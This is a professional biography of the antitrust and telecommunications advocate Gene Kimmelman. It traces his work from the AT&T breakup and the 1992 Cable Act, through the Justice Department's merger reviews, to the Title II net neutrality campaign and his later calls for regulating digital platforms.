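# Gene Kimmelman: a professional biography

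## Education, consumer advocacy and the Senate, 1977–2009

Gene Kimmelman is an American lawyer who has worked on antitrust, telecommunications and technology policy since 1981. He has spent most of those years as an advocate for consumer groups in Washington, and has also worked on the staff of the US Senate and at the Department of Justice. He represented consumers in the breakup of the AT&T telephone monopoly, helped pass the 1992 law that put cable television prices back under regulation, and later turned to the power of large internet companies.

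| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| From 1981 | Staff attorney, Public Citizen's Congress Watch |
| 1984–1993 | Legislative director, Consumer Federation of America |
| 1993–1995 | Chief counsel and staff director, Senate antitrust subcommittee |
| 1995–2009 | Consumers Union, finally as vice president for federal and international affairs |
| 2009–2012 | Chief counsel for competition policy and intergovernmental relations, Antitrust Division, Department of Justice |
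| 2012–2014 | New America Foundation |
| January 2014–January 2021 | Public Knowledge: president and chief executive until 2019, then senior adviser |
| January 2021–August 2022 | Department of Justice |
| Since 2022 | Fellowships at Harvard and Yale |

The dates up to 2009 come from the Department of Justice's April 2009 press release, *Antitrust Division Senior Leadership Named*. Other accounts differ slightly. In *Who Are These Guys*, a 2003 profile of Kimmelman and his allies, the trade journalist Alicia Mundy writes that he was at the Consumer Federation from 1983.

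### Denmark and the telephone monopoly

Kimmelman graduated from Brown University in 1977 and from the University of Virginia's law school in 1981. He studied in Denmark twice, first for a year as an undergraduate and later as a Fulbright Fellow in Copenhagen University's graduate programme on the public sector. In a 2015 interview published in *Net Neutrality and the Public Interest*, he told the media scholar Jennifer Holt (2016) that Denmark gave him "a framework for thinking about political power". He compared welfare states, asked why Denmark and Sweden could do things that the United States could not, and looked for answers in culture and the strength of labour unions. In Washington he turned to the narrower question of which small changes are worth having and which of them last.

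His first job was at Congress Watch, the lobbying arm of Public Citizen, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader founded. There he defended the food stamps programme and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, then took up the consumer side of the government's case against AT&T.

Antitrust law forbids agreements, mergers and conduct by dominant firms that harm competition, and the government usually enforces it case by case. AT&T owned most of the country's local telephone lines and the dominant long-distance service, and its long-distance rivals needed those local lines to reach their customers. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974 and settled in 1982. In 1984 AT&T gave up its local companies, which became seven regional firms. This was a structural remedy, which sells off or separates part of a firm. The settlement also contained a conduct remedy, which is a rule about how a firm behaves.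 It required the local companies to give every long-distance carrier the same quality of connection that AT&T got. Someone has to monitor compliance with a conduct remedy for as long as the firm would profit from breaking it.

Telephone companies were also under a duty of common carriage, which obliges a network operator to serve all customers without unreasonable discrimination. Title II of the Communications Act applies that duty to telecommunications services. Kimmelman told Holt that US law never banned every kind of discrimination by carriers, so each new service could reopen the argument about what counts as reasonable. He said the largest companies could sustain that argument better than anyone else, and "even when they were losing, they were fundamentally winning". He thought the rules still held them back somewhat, and he saw the later fight over net neutrality as a continuation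 of the same dispute.

Under antitrust law, merger review allows the government to act before a deal harms competition. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, reprinted in the House Judiciary Committee's *Direct Broadcast Satellite Service and Competition in the Multichannel Video Distribution Market* (2001), bars acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" in any line of commerce in any section of the country. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examines a deal and can sue to stop it or settle for remedies in a consent decree. When the firms hold communications licences, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) separately decides whether transferring them serves the public interest.

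### The 1992 Cable Act

Congress deregulated cable prices in 1984, hoping that competition would hold them down. Kimmelman later told the House Judiciary Committee that rates then rose about three times as fast as inflation. In September 1992 The Christian Science Monitor's *Cable TV Industry Fights Proposed Federal Rules* reported his estimate that cable operators competed in only 50 of 11,000 local markets, and that prices there averaged 30 per cent less. The comparison probably overstates the effect of competition, since a second company will tend to build where costs are low. FCC data that he cited a decade later showed a saving of 14 per cent.

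An antitrust suit was little use here, because a lawful monopoly can charge high prices without breaking antitrust law. The alternative was ex ante regulation, which sets rules for firms in advance.

By Mundy's account, Kimmelman waited for rates to climb and saw his chance in 1989, when Senator John Danforth, a conservative Republican from Missouri, complained about them. Mark Cooper, the Consumer Federation's economist, did research and built coalitions. Kimmelman, Cooper and two other advocates, Andrew Schwartzman and Jeff Chester, turned complaints from teachers and civic associations into a large number of calls and letters to Congress. Kimmelman also worked on the bill with Representatives Ed Markey and Billy Tauzin.

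The coalition needed money and votes that consumer groups did not have, and it found some of both among businesses with their own disputes with cable. The Consumer Federation publicly endorsed advertisements that the National Association of Broadcasters paid for. The broadcasters wanted retransmission consent. Cable systems had been carrying local stations without paying them, and the new provision would let a station either negotiate a fee or insist on free carriage, known as "must-carry". The Los Angeles Times' *Whose Cable Bill Is This, Anyway?* (1992) reported an estimate by the head of CBS that the fees could bring local broadcasters between $300 million and $1 billion a year. The article also identified the General Motors subsidiary Hughes as a beneficiary, because it was about to launch a satellite television service and wanted access to cable channels. John Hendricks, founder of the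 Discovery Channel, complained that such companies had captured a bill that began with "good intentions".

The resulting law regulated the price of the basic tier, which held local stations, public television and government channels. Local authorities oversaw those rates under FCC guidelines and, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Wired Cable Bill Will Benefit Customers*, could also challenge increases for channels such as CNN or ESPN before the FCC. Premium channels such as HBO stayed exempt. Cable companies that owned programming had to sell it to satellite and microwave competitors on reasonable terms, and cities could no longer grant one company an exclusive franchise. The FCC had to write minimum standards for customer service. The price controls were meant to apply until the access rules brought in competitors.

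President George H. W. Bush objected to the bill as costly and unnecessary. The House passed it by 280 to 128 and the Senate by 74 to 25, a vote that a trade newsletter among the papers of FCC commissioner James Quello (1992) called veto-proof. Bush vetoed the bill, and on October 5, 1992, Congress overrode one of his vetoes for the first time. White House press secretary Marlin Fitzwater (1992) maintained that the administration's approach of increasing competition would have done more to lower prices.

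A week before the override, The New York Times profiled Kimmelman as the advocate who had divided the bill's opponents. According to Mundy, Nader, Kimmelman's former employer, warned that retransmission fees could add as much as $1 billion to cable operators' costs and raise subscribers' bills, and that the more cable earned, the more broadcasters could demand. "This is what happens when you outmaneuver yourself," Nader said, and he called Kimmelman a "hybrid" consumer advocate. Chester, who had worked on the same campaign, still thought in 2003 that the concession was a mistake and that consumers were paying for it.

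Mundy records no direct answer to Nader. Kimmelman told her that he had been in an "unholy alliance" with cable against the telephone companies before he joined the broadcasters against cable, and that he did it all for consumers. He gave a fuller defence in 2005, when broadcasters wanted cable systems to carry five or six digital services from each station and he took cable's side. In Next TV's *Multicast Aligns Cable, Consumer Groups*, he said that he judged each issue by its effect on consumers, and that the 1992 rule had covered a single channel per station and had been part of a much larger package. That is a reasonable defence of must-carry, but it does not quite address Nader's complaint, which was about the fees.

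Kimmelman's own regret about the Act was that his side lost control of what followed. He told Holt that the advocates had won nearly everything they asked for, but when they moved on to implementation, they faced an industry whose top priority was undoing the law. Every cable operator was fighting, and consumers were hard to organise before the internet. Reports from the time support his account of the resistance. A lawyer for one operator told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that some companies were "fighting for their survival" in the courts, and a critique from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, counted 24 separate FCC rulemakings that would tie up the commission's staff for two or three years. The Cato critique, however, blamed the law's design, arguing that Congress had left out the measures that would have brought real competition. Congress itself ended rate regulation in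 1996.

### The Senate and the Telecommunications Act of 1996

In 1993 Kimmelman became chief counsel and staff director of the Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee, working for Senator Howard Metzenbaum, an Ohio Democrat. He told Holt that the work extended well beyond antitrust, to the Brady handgun bill and the assault weapons ban. He also said he learned from meeting with lobbyists, who would arrive with five prepared arguments and use up half an hour without finding out what mattered to the person in front of them. He has advised asking about that first ever since.

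Metzenbaum retired at the start of 1995, and that year Kimmelman joined Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. He therefore worked in the Senate and then at Consumers Union during the Clinton years. No earlier post at the Department of Justice appears in the department's 2009 biography of him or in the career summary he gave researchers in 2001 for UNC's *Consumers Union Advocate Summary*.

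At Consumers Union, he represented consumers while Congress debated the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act removed legal barriers that kept telephone companies, cable companies and electric utilities out of one another's markets. It also phased out the regulation of cable rates, on the expectation that these companies would enter those markets. Consumers Union later often recalled that the cable industry's chief lobbyist had told senators in 1995 that cable companies were "the most likely competitors to local phone monopolies".

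Kimmelman (2002), in *Testimony of Mr. Gene Kimmelman*, told the Senate that telephone companies had all but abandoned cable, that utilities had struggled to enter the market, and that cable rates had risen 36 per cent in five years, nearly three times the rate of inflation. Cable companies blamed the cost of programming and new equipment. He replied that advertising revenue offset much of the programming cost, that the largest operators part-owned about a third of national and regional programming, and that revenues had grown faster than operating costs.

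The cable industry had a stronger answer than Kimmelman acknowledged. Robert Sachs, president of its trade association, told the House committee that cable companies had invested roughly $55 billion in their networks since the Act. Kimmelman's comparison with operating costs leaves out capital spending. William Kennard, who chaired the FCC in the later Clinton years, told Mundy that if the commission had listened to Kimmelman and regulated rates, the country would still be waiting for cable companies to build residential broadband. Kennard also thought that Kimmelman spoke for middle-class readers of *Consumer Reports* and had opposed efforts to bring the internet to inner-city schools. Kimmelman complained that Kennard pursued small projects and did not address the industry's consolidation.

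That consolidation began within three months of the Act, when Bell Atlantic and NYNEX, two neighbouring firms of the seven created by the AT&T breakup, agreed to merge. The Antitrust Division under Joel Klein allowed the merger in 1997, and Kimmelman reportedly criticised Klein for failing to stop it. The account is second-hand and does not give his reasons, though the obvious one is that each company was likely to enter the other's territory, the kind of competition the Act had promised.

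### EchoStar and DirecTV

In October 2001 EchoStar, the owner of Dish Network, agreed to buy DirecTV, the satellite service that Hughes had launched with help from the 1992 Act. Next TV's *Ergen Defends Merger as Foes Line Up* put the price at $25.8 billion. The two companies had about 90 per cent of the satellite television market. Most households could choose between the two satellite services and a local cable company, so the merger would cut their options from three to two. By Kimmelman's figures, about 13 million rural homes had no cable and would go from two options to one.

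Kimmelman had a long record of opposing media mergers. According to Mundy, Senator Mike DeWine remarked at a hearing that he had never before heard Kimmelman support one. But Kimmelman wrote in his testimony that the merger "must be rejected, unless the problems are adequately addressed" before it closed. He added that he would rather seize the opportunity than refuse it out of hand.

He told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in March 2002, published as *Dominance in the Sky* (2003), that the cable monopoly was the problem with television for about 90 per cent of consumers. He said satellite had not restrained cable prices, even in cities where it carried local stations. A combined satellite company would stop transmitting the same channels twice and could use the freed capacity to carry local stations in more places, which most viewers wanted but could not yet get by satellite. It might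 also offer faster internet service at lower cost. He admitted that some of this might happen without a merger.

He asked for two safeguards in return. The first was that EchoStar give rural customers the same prices, installation offers and service as customers in the nearest competitive market. By March he had added an alternative, the sale of enough satellite capacity to set up a new rural competitor. The second was that the FCC license a newcomer such as Northpoint, which planned to send television from ground-based towers over the satellite companies' frequencies. He wanted the FCC to set its conditions first, and the Justice Department to decide afterwards whether a divestiture was still necessary. In February, *Comments of Consumers Union, the Consumer Federation of America* (Kimmelman, Murray and colleagues, 2002) addressed the FCC directly.

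Robert Pitofsky, a former chairman of the FTC, testified against the deal at both hearings. The Supreme Court had held in a 1963 banking case that gains to competition in one market cannot excuse a loss in another, so he argued that better service in cities could not justify a rural monopoly. He also distrusted the promise of equal prices. Government would have to monitor rates and terms in every community, he said, and the promise would do nothing for service or technology. If the merger weakened competition in cities, rural customers would be tied to inflated urban prices. Kimmelman retorted that Pitofsky had accepted just as much regulation in his own consent decrees for Time Warner's mergers with Turner and AOL. Pitofsky answered that those had been close calls, unlike a merger that reduced two firms to one.

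Pitofsky seems to have had the stronger argument, partly because Kimmelman insisted that cable and satellite were largely separate markets. If they were, the merger would create a satellite monopoly everywhere, which strengthened the antitrust case against it. Kimmelman responded by asking for a view "much broader" than antitrust, but the Justice Department could not set the Clayton Act aside. His rescue plan was also shaky. The head of a rural telecommunications cooperative pointed out that Northpoint had no licence, no revenue and a known interference problem.

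TVWeek reported that a congressman questioned Pitofsky's objectivity because his law firm represented Pegasus, a satellite television company opposed to the merger. Kimmelman, who was on the other side, had been a high school classmate of Charles Ergen, EchoStar's chief executive, according to Mundy. This is consistent with a vLex profile of Ergen, which places his childhood in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Kimmelman also went to high school. Kimmelman did not mention the connection in his written statement to the Senate. There is no evidence that it influenced him or that the two were close, and his position was consistent with his ten years of anger at cable prices, which is how Schwartzman explained it. Less friendly observers told Mundy that Kimmelman secretly preferred large monopolies because regulators can extract concessions from them.

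The FCC refused the merger on October 10, 2002, the Justice Department sued to block it at the end of the month, and Ergen then abandoned it. Charles James, head of the Antitrust Division, said the merger would give EchoStar "control of the skies", according to TV Technology's *Ergen Throws in the Towel*.

Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation, which already owned the Fox network, then moved to buy DirecTV. Kimmelman told Mundy in 2003 that he would accept that deal too if Congress denied Murdoch the benefits of must-carry and retransmission consent. He argued that Congress had not written those rules with a broadcaster that owned its own distribution system in mind. Five telecommunications lawyers told Mundy that Congress would not act. Kimmelman stayed at Consumers Union until April 2009, when he joined the Antitrust Division.

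## The Antitrust Division and New America, 2009–2014

Christine Varney, President Barack Obama's first head of the Antitrust Division, made Kimmelman her Chief Counsel for Competition Policy and Intergovernmental Relations. The trade journalist Eggerton described him in *Kimmelman Gets Top Antitrust Post* as a "frequent critic of media concentration and cable prices". Several of the companies he had criticised soon brought mergers to the Division.

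The Department of Justice announced his appointment along with those of the deputies who would run most of the Division's work. Molly Boast and William Cavanaugh, both experienced litigators, oversaw civil cases. Carl Shapiro, a Berkeley economist, led the economic analysis, and Philip Weiser, a law professor, handled international, policy and appellate matters. According to *Meet the New US Antitrust Leadership*, a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, career lawyer Scott Hammond ran criminal enforcement.

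Kimmelman had no caseload of this kind. The announcement described his career but not his duties. His title suggests that he gave policy advice, some of it overlapping with Weiser's, and dealt with Congress, the states and other agencies. The head of the Division decided whether to sue or settle, and advice to her seldom becomes public. When he left in July 2012, the Washington Post called him Obama's "secret weapon" on antitrust in a headline. It linked him with two mergers that the Division allowed on conditions and with the Division's suits against AT&T and Apple. It is unclear how much he changed any of those decisions.

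### Ticketmaster and Live Nation

In February 2009 Ticketmaster agreed to merge with Live Nation, the largest concert promoter in the United States. Ticketmaster handled primary ticketing, the first sale of a ticket, for more than 80 per cent of major concert venues. Live Nation had been Ticketmaster's biggest client and had just started its own ticketing service, so the merger would remove a new competitor. It would also put the main ticket seller and the main supplier of concerts under one owner, so a venue that wanted a different ticket seller would have to worry about losing shows.

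The Department of Justice and 17 states filed a complaint on January 25, 2010, alleging that Ticketmaster's merger with Live Nation would substantially lessen competition in primary ticketing for major venues. A settlement filed the same day required Ticketmaster to sell Paciolan, a smaller ticketing business, and license its software to the promoter AEG, Live Nation's main rival. The terms were meant to create two new competitors.

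The conduct rules ran for ten years. Under the Department of Justice's *Final Judgment* (2010), the merged company could not retaliate against a venue for using another ticket seller, or make its concerts conditional on the use of Ticketmaster. It could still bundle its services and use its own business judgement about where to put shows. A venue that lost concerts after changing ticket sellers therefore had to show why it had lost them, and Live Nation held most of the evidence.

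The department had a respectable case for settling. The government had not won a court case against a vertical merger, one between firms at different stages of supply, for decades, and a trial on that part of the deal could have left venues with no protection. Representative Bill Pascrell of New Jersey and other members of Congress had urged the department to block the merger, and consumer groups also protested. They doubted that rules could restrain a company with so much to gain from breaking them. Kimmelman reportedly helped oversee the review, which put him on the opposite side from people he had worked with for years.

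Ten years later the department came close to conceding the critics' point. In *Plaintiff United States' Memorandum in Support of Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2020), the Department of Justice said Live Nation had violated the judgment "repeatedly and over the course of several years". It had found that the company threatened to withhold concerts from venues that were considering other ticket sellers. The department responded with more conduct regulation. The amended judgment ran for another five and a half years, with an independent monitor and a penalty of $1 million per violation.

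The settlement's structural remedies were not much more effective. AEG chose other software and built its own ticketing service, but Ticketmaster kept its dominant share. AEG (2026) has since told a federal court that it saw "firsthand the limitations of the behavioral remedies" and how hard it was to detect violations. AEG would gain from a weaker Live Nation, but the department's own 2020 filing supports its account on this point.

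On May 23, 2024, the Department of Justice and a group of states sued to separate the two businesses, according to the department's case docket. The trial began in March 2026. A week later, the department, under a new administration, settled, and most of the states continued the case without it.

Under the terms listed in Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026), Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster, accept an eight-year extension of the existing decree and set up a $280 million fund for the states' claims. Ticketmaster's service fees at Live Nation's own amphitheatres could not exceed 15 per cent. New exclusive ticketing contracts could last no more than four years, and outside promoters could sell up to half of their tickets through competing platforms. Houghton also lists the sale of 13 venues, but MLex's *US DOJ files impact statement on Live Nation deal* (2026), which summarises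 the department's own filing, describes 13 exclusive booking agreements with amphitheatres. That would be a smaller concession, since Live Nation would give up booking rights rather than the venues themselves.

The states won anyway. On April 15 a jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised primary ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had monopolised large amphitheatres and required artists to use its promotion services in order to play in them. The jury put the average overcharge at $1.72 a ticket, which the law triples when calculating damages.

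The Tunney Act, a 1974 law, requires a federal judge, Arun Subramanian, to decide whether the department's settlement is in the public interest. The Department of Justice (2026) argued in July that this review is "deferential to the United States" and opposed the states' request for internal evidence about the deal. The Progressive Policy Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, reminded the court that Congress had made it the final arbiter. In October Live Nation disclosed earlier contacts with the White House, including a February call between President Trump and the company's chief executive, and the states want the judge to examine them. As of late November 2026 he had not ruled. A trial on the states' request for a breakup could start in February 2027.

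The department's main defence, reported in Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*, is that the settlement would free artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win. This argument has some merit, because appeals could delay a breakup into 2028. Still, the proposal extends rules that the department accused Live Nation of breaking for years. A better argument for the deal is that some of its new terms, such as the limit on exclusive contracts, are easier to check than a ban on retaliation.

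### Comcast and NBCUniversal

Comcast, the largest US cable operator and home internet provider, agreed in December 2009 to take control of NBCUniversal. The deal would give it the NBC network, a film studio, a group of cable channels and part of the video service Hulu. Comcast could then withhold programmes from its competitors or charge them more. The Division worried most about online video. It was small in 2010 but looked like the first serious alternative to a cable subscription, something Kimmelman had waited for since 1984.

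The Division and the FCC approved the deal in January 2011, with conditions that ran for about seven years. Comcast had to offer NBCUniversal's programmes to online services on terms comparable to those cable and satellite companies received, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over price. Comcast gave up its say in running Hulu but kept its financial stake. It also promised not to discriminate against other companies' internet traffic. This commitment was close to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat lawful traffic alike.

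Varney (2011), in *Vigorously Enforcing the Antitrust Laws in the Obama Administration*, defended this approach. The argument for conditions is stronger for Comcast and NBCUniversal than it was for Ticketmaster. The two companies mostly did not compete with each other, so there was little overlap to sell off, and blocking the deal would have given up any savings from it. An access rule addressed the specific danger that Comcast would withhold programmes from its competitors. In June 2011 the Division rewrote its guide to merger remedies to allow more use of conduct remedies, particularly in vertical mergers. The next administration withdrew the guide in 2018.

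Senator Al Franken of Minnesota opposed the merger, and FCC commissioner Michael Copps voted against it. Two of Kimmelman's former employers, Consumers Union and the Consumer Federation of America, also opposed it in comments to the FCC. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgments* reported that the department had read those comments and consulted the FCC extensively so that the two agencies' remedies would fit together. This coordination matches the "intergovernmental relations" in Kimmelman's title, and press accounts say he helped lead the approval. Varney, not Kimmelman, testified for the Division at a U.S. Senate hearing on the merger.

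In a 2013 paper, the Cato Institute also criticized the settlements in both mergers, along with a third covering Google's purchase of the flight-data company ITA. It said they were in effect regulation and burdened the department with monitoring, for which it was "not well-suited". Cato wanted less intervention and the consumer groups wanted more, but both doubted that antitrust lawyers could supervise a company for years.

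The results are harder to judge in Comcast's case than in Live Nation's. In 2012 Comcast agreed to pay $800,000 after the FCC investigated whether it had properly advertised the stand-alone internet service it had promised. Two years later, after months of poor picture quality for Netflix customers, Netflix agreed to pay Comcast for a direct connection to Comcast's network. The 2011 conditions covered how Comcast treated traffic on its own network but did not clearly cover the terms on which traffic entered it, so the dispute shifted to those terms. Online video still grew enormously before the conditions expired in 2018, though it might have done so without them.

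The department itself seems to have lost some faith in the approach. When Comcast tried to buy Time Warner Cable in 2014, it offered to extend the NBCUniversal conditions to its new customers. This did not persuade regulators, and Comcast abandoned the purchase in April 2015. Next TV's *‘Too Much Power’ Led Comcast Into Baer Trap Over TWC Merger* reported a 2016 speech by Bill Baer, by then acting Associate Attorney General, the department's third-ranking official. Baer counted the deal among 39 mergers the department had challenged or blocked under Obama.

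### AT&T and Apple

AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile USA for $39 billion, and Varney left in the middle of the Division's review (Catan and Chon, 2011). Her chief of staff, Sharis Pozen, became acting head of the Division in August 2011, and the department sued at the end of that month rather than seek conditions on the deal.

Four national carriers then had over 90 per cent of US wireless connections. AT&T was the second largest, and T-Mobile, the fourth, tended to compete by charging less. The department argued that losing T-Mobile would raise prices and make it easier for the remaining three to follow one another's lead. AT&T answered that it was short of radio spectrum and that the merger would let it bring fast mobile internet to 97 per cent of Americans. FCC staff doubted that it needed T-Mobile to do this. AT&T dropped the deal in December, and T-Mobile received $3 billion in cash plus spectrum.

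AT&T's argument for buying T-Mobile resembled the one Kimmelman had accepted from EchoStar in 2002, when he was willing to lose a competitor in exchange for better rural service. Press accounts say he opposed the AT&T deal inside the Division, but none explains how he weighed the two deals. T-Mobile's later history supports the decision to sue. In 2013 it abolished two-year contracts, and the larger carriers gradually followed.

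The e-books case was about an agreement on prices. Amazon had been selling many new e-books for $9.99, often at a loss, and publishers feared that readers would come to expect that price. In early 2010, as Apple prepared to launch the iPad, five large publishers signed contracts with Apple that let them set retail prices and gave Apple 30 per cent of each sale. Each contract also let Apple match any lower price elsewhere, which gave the publishers a strong reason to impose the same arrangement on Amazon. Prices of many new titles rose to $12.99 or $14.99.

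The department sued Apple and the five publishers in April 2012, accusing them of conspiring. Three publishers settled at once, agreeing to end the contracts and to let retailers discount for two years. In her last week at the Division, Pozen (2012) included the case in a review of its work, *Promoting Competition and Innovation Through Vigorous Enforcement of the Antitrust Laws*.

Kimmelman reportedly favoured taking Apple to court. Senator Charles Schumer of New York urged the department to drop the suit, arguing that it would help Amazon regain the position it held before Apple arrived, when it had about 90 per cent of the e-book market. His concern about Amazon was fair, but it did little to justify a price agreement. A judge found Apple liable in 2013, an appeals court agreed in 2015, and Apple paid $450 million, most of it to e-book buyers.

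### The 2012 speech and New America

On June 21, 2012, shortly before he left, Kimmelman gave a speech that the Department of Justice published as "Antitrust Enforcement and Media Industries: Competition and Beyond". The title points to the old question in media policy of whether the government should judge a merger by more than its effect on prices and service. In an article that January, Pozen (2012) had given the Division's view that enforcement protects consumers from higher prices, lower quality and less innovation, and can also "preserve multiple sources of ideas and opinions".

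On that view, a wider range of opinion is a benefit of protecting competition, and the Division cannot block a merger for the sake of diversity alone. The FCC has more freedom because it applies a public interest test. At the Division, Kimmelman had to work within the limits he had wanted to look beyond in the EchoStar case.

MLex's *Kimmelman’s departure another blow to Justice Department* (2012) described him as a "tenacious advocate and sometimes-bomb-thrower" whose job had required an about-face: he had to work behind the scenes as an inside player, amid political and bureaucratic pressures. The change may have been smaller than it looked from outside, since he had experience of such work from the Senate and had always been ready to bargain as a lobbyist.

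He next directed the Internet Freedom and Human Rights project at the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank. PYMNTS's *U.S.: Kimmelman to serve Global Internet Freedom and Human Rights Project* (2012) described the project's aims as helping civil society organisations shape internet policy and supporting the use of technology for free expression. The work was further from antitrust than anything he had done since the 1980s, and there is little public record of his own part in it. In January 2014, according to TV Technology's *Public Knowledge Appoints Gene Kimmelman as New President and CEO*, he succeeded Gigi Sohn as head of Public Knowledge, which she had left for the FCC.

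## Public Knowledge and the regulation of platforms, 2014–2021

Public Knowledge is a non-profit group in Washington that works on copyright, telecommunications and internet policy. It lobbies Congress and the FCC for affordable communications, consumer protection and free expression online. Eggerton's *Kimmelman Tapped to Head Public Knowledge* reported that Sohn had left in late 2013 to become a top aide to Tom Wheeler, the new FCC chairman. The group announced Kimmelman's appointment on January 15, 2014, according to the Benton Foundation's *Benton Statement on Appointment of Gene Kimmelman as Public Knowledge President* (2014). Michael Copps, a board member who welcomed him, had voted as an FCC commissioner against the Comcast merger that Kimmelman helped to approve.

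Kimmelman's first plans concerned organising more than antitrust. He told TV Technology that he wanted public interest and human rights groups to coordinate their policies and train young advocates together in a shared Policy Strategy Center. The training continued as a fellowship programme throughout his time at Public Knowledge. His turn towards competition policy shows mainly in the group's later work. It hired Charlotte Slaiman, a former FTC attorney, as competition policy counsel, and it opposed AT&T's purchase of Time Warner. In June 2019 Kimmelman testified about platforms and the press before the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee.

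### The campaign for Title II

The day before Public Knowledge announced Kimmelman's appointment, a federal appeals court struck down most of the FCC's net neutrality rules. The FCC had classified broadband as an "information service" under Title I of the Communications Act, and the court held that it could not impose common carriage on companies it had chosen not to classify as common carriers. The FCC could either write weaker rules or reclassify broadband under Title II. Wheeler first proposed weaker rules, which would have let internet providers charge websites for faster delivery on "commercially reasonable" terms, but most activists demanded reclassification.

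Kimmelman described the campaign to Holt in September 2015, seven months after it succeeded. He had first considered the votes in Congress, which funds the FCC and can overturn its rules. He thought the House was hopeless for years to come. But in the Senate, opponents would need a supermajority to defeat a rule that the president supported, and rural states have as many senators as populous ones. Public Knowledge therefore worked with CompTel (now INCOMPAS), a group of smaller telecommunications firms that mostly served small businesses and had some influence in rural states. It also tried to bring in rural grassroots groups, while other organisations concentrated on internet start-ups.

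Up to September 2014, the advocates never counted more than 20 senators in favour of Title II, even though millions of people had already emailed in support of net neutrality. Kimmelman said that Wheeler understood the argument for Title II but feared that Congress would overrule him and kept trying milder versions.

White House officials were weighing three options: Title II, very light regulation, or something in between. Kimmelman said this White House almost always chose something in between. By his account, that changed in late October, when officials realised that the Democrats were about to lose the Senate. President Obama could expect little from Congress in his last two years and turned to executive action on immigration, pollution and Cuba. Title II suited this strategy because it was the simplest option to explain and the biggest political win. Obama publicly called for it on November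 10, and the FCC adopted it on February 26, 2015, by three votes to two.

Kimmelman thought the timing was decisive. He said that if the question had come up while Obama was looking for senators to defend his nuclear agreement with Iran, the White House would have avoided a second fight and let the FCC settle for a compromise. He worried that activists would conclude that the same kind of campaign would always win. The warning was fair, but he probably gave the activists too little credit. The Democrats' loss of the Senate explains why the White House was ready for a fight, but the public campaign helps explain why it chose this issue.

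Kimmelman had also disagreed with some activists about what to ask for. Public Knowledge always supported Title II in public, but he was privately willing to discuss other legal routes with the FCC and the White House, provided those routes protected small companies and free expression. He warned that even Title II bars only *unreasonable* discrimination, so case-by-case disputes would continue. Some activists were saying that anything short of Title II would be a sham. He told Holt that the result would have been "calamitous" if they had acted on that view and opposed a compromise. He also valued some legal uncertainty because, in his experience, internet providers had avoided some profitable practices for fear of provoking stricter rules.

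The activists had a better legal case than he allowed. Courts had twice rejected the FCC's attempts to police internet providers without Title II, in 2010 and 2014, and might well have rejected a third. After reclassifying broadband, the FCC banned providers outright from blocking lawful traffic, slowing it down, or taking payment to give some of it priority. An appeals court upheld these rules in 2016.

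Kimmelman's prediction was accurate outside those three bans. By the end of 2015, T-Mobile and Comcast were offering video that did not count against customers' data limits, a practice called zero-rating. Advocates disagreed about whether it broke the rules, and Kimmelman said he might object to one such service and not another. In January 2017 FCC staff criticised zero-rating by AT&T and Verizon, and the next chairman closed the inquiry within weeks.

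Kimmelman had also warned that a new administration could interpret Title II differently. The FCC under President Trump went further and stopped applying Title II to broadband in December 2017. In May 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to reverse the repeal, but the House never voted on the measure. Republicans from Maine, Alaska and Louisiana joined the Senate Democrats, which suggests that Kimmelman was right to pay attention to rural states. The FCC restored the rules in April 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck them down, holding that broadband is an information service. The Supreme Court had ruled the previous year that judges no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a future FCC cannot easily reverse the result. Public Knowledge and its allies decided in August 2025 not to appeal. That left the United States without federal net neutrality rules,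 although California and some other states have their own.

### AT&T and Time Warner

In October 2016 AT&T agreed to buy Time Warner, the owner of HBO, CNN and the Warner Bros. studio, for about $85 billion. AT&T had bought DirecTV the year before and was now the country's largest pay-television distributor. Kimmelman opposed the deal, arguing that it would harm consumers and hinder competition. Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal had posed much the same danger.

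The Justice Department sued in November 2017. Makan Delrahim, the head of the Antitrust Division, distrusted conduct remedies and would not accept the kind of settlement the Division had made with Comcast. Carl Shapiro, Kimmelman's former colleague there, was the government's main economic witness. He calculated that AT&T could raise other distributors' costs by threatening to withhold channels, and that those distributors' customers would pay part of the increase.

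AT&T responded by writing its own conduct remedy. It promised distributors seven years of arbitration over the price of Time Warner's Turner channels and said it would not cut them off while a dispute was pending. In June 2018 Judge Richard Leon allowed the merger without conditions. He found that the government had not proved its prediction about prices, and gave weight to the arbitration offer. An appeals court upheld his decision in February 2019. In 2022 AT&T gave up the business, by then called WarnerMedia, in a merger with Discovery. The purchase had turned out badly for AT&T, but that does not show whether it would have harmed competition as Kimmelman feared.

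### A digital platform agency

Kimmelman stepped down as president of Public Knowledge five months after the appeal ended. The group announced the change on July 15, 2019, according to Axios' *Chris Lewis named CEO of Public Knowledge in D.C.* Chris Lewis, its chief lobbyist, became president and chief executive. Kimmelman became senior adviser, working on competition in technology markets and running the fellowship programme, according to Public Knowledge. He kept that post until he left for the Justice Department in January 2021. Some profiles treat the two jobs as one, and an article he published the day after the announcement still described him as president.

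In *Only Regulation Can Jumpstart Competition in Big Tech*, written for Fortune, Kimmelman and Slaiman (2019) argued that large platforms would remain dominant even if they never broke the law. A social network is more useful when more of a person's friends belong to it, which economists call a network effect. Serving an extra user costs a software company almost nothing. Data also becomes more valuable when combined. Google can read a flight time in someone's email, check traffic on its maps and tell that person when to leave, while a rival maps app lacks the flight information. Habit also protects dominant platforms, since few people test Bing every few months to see if it has caught up with Google.

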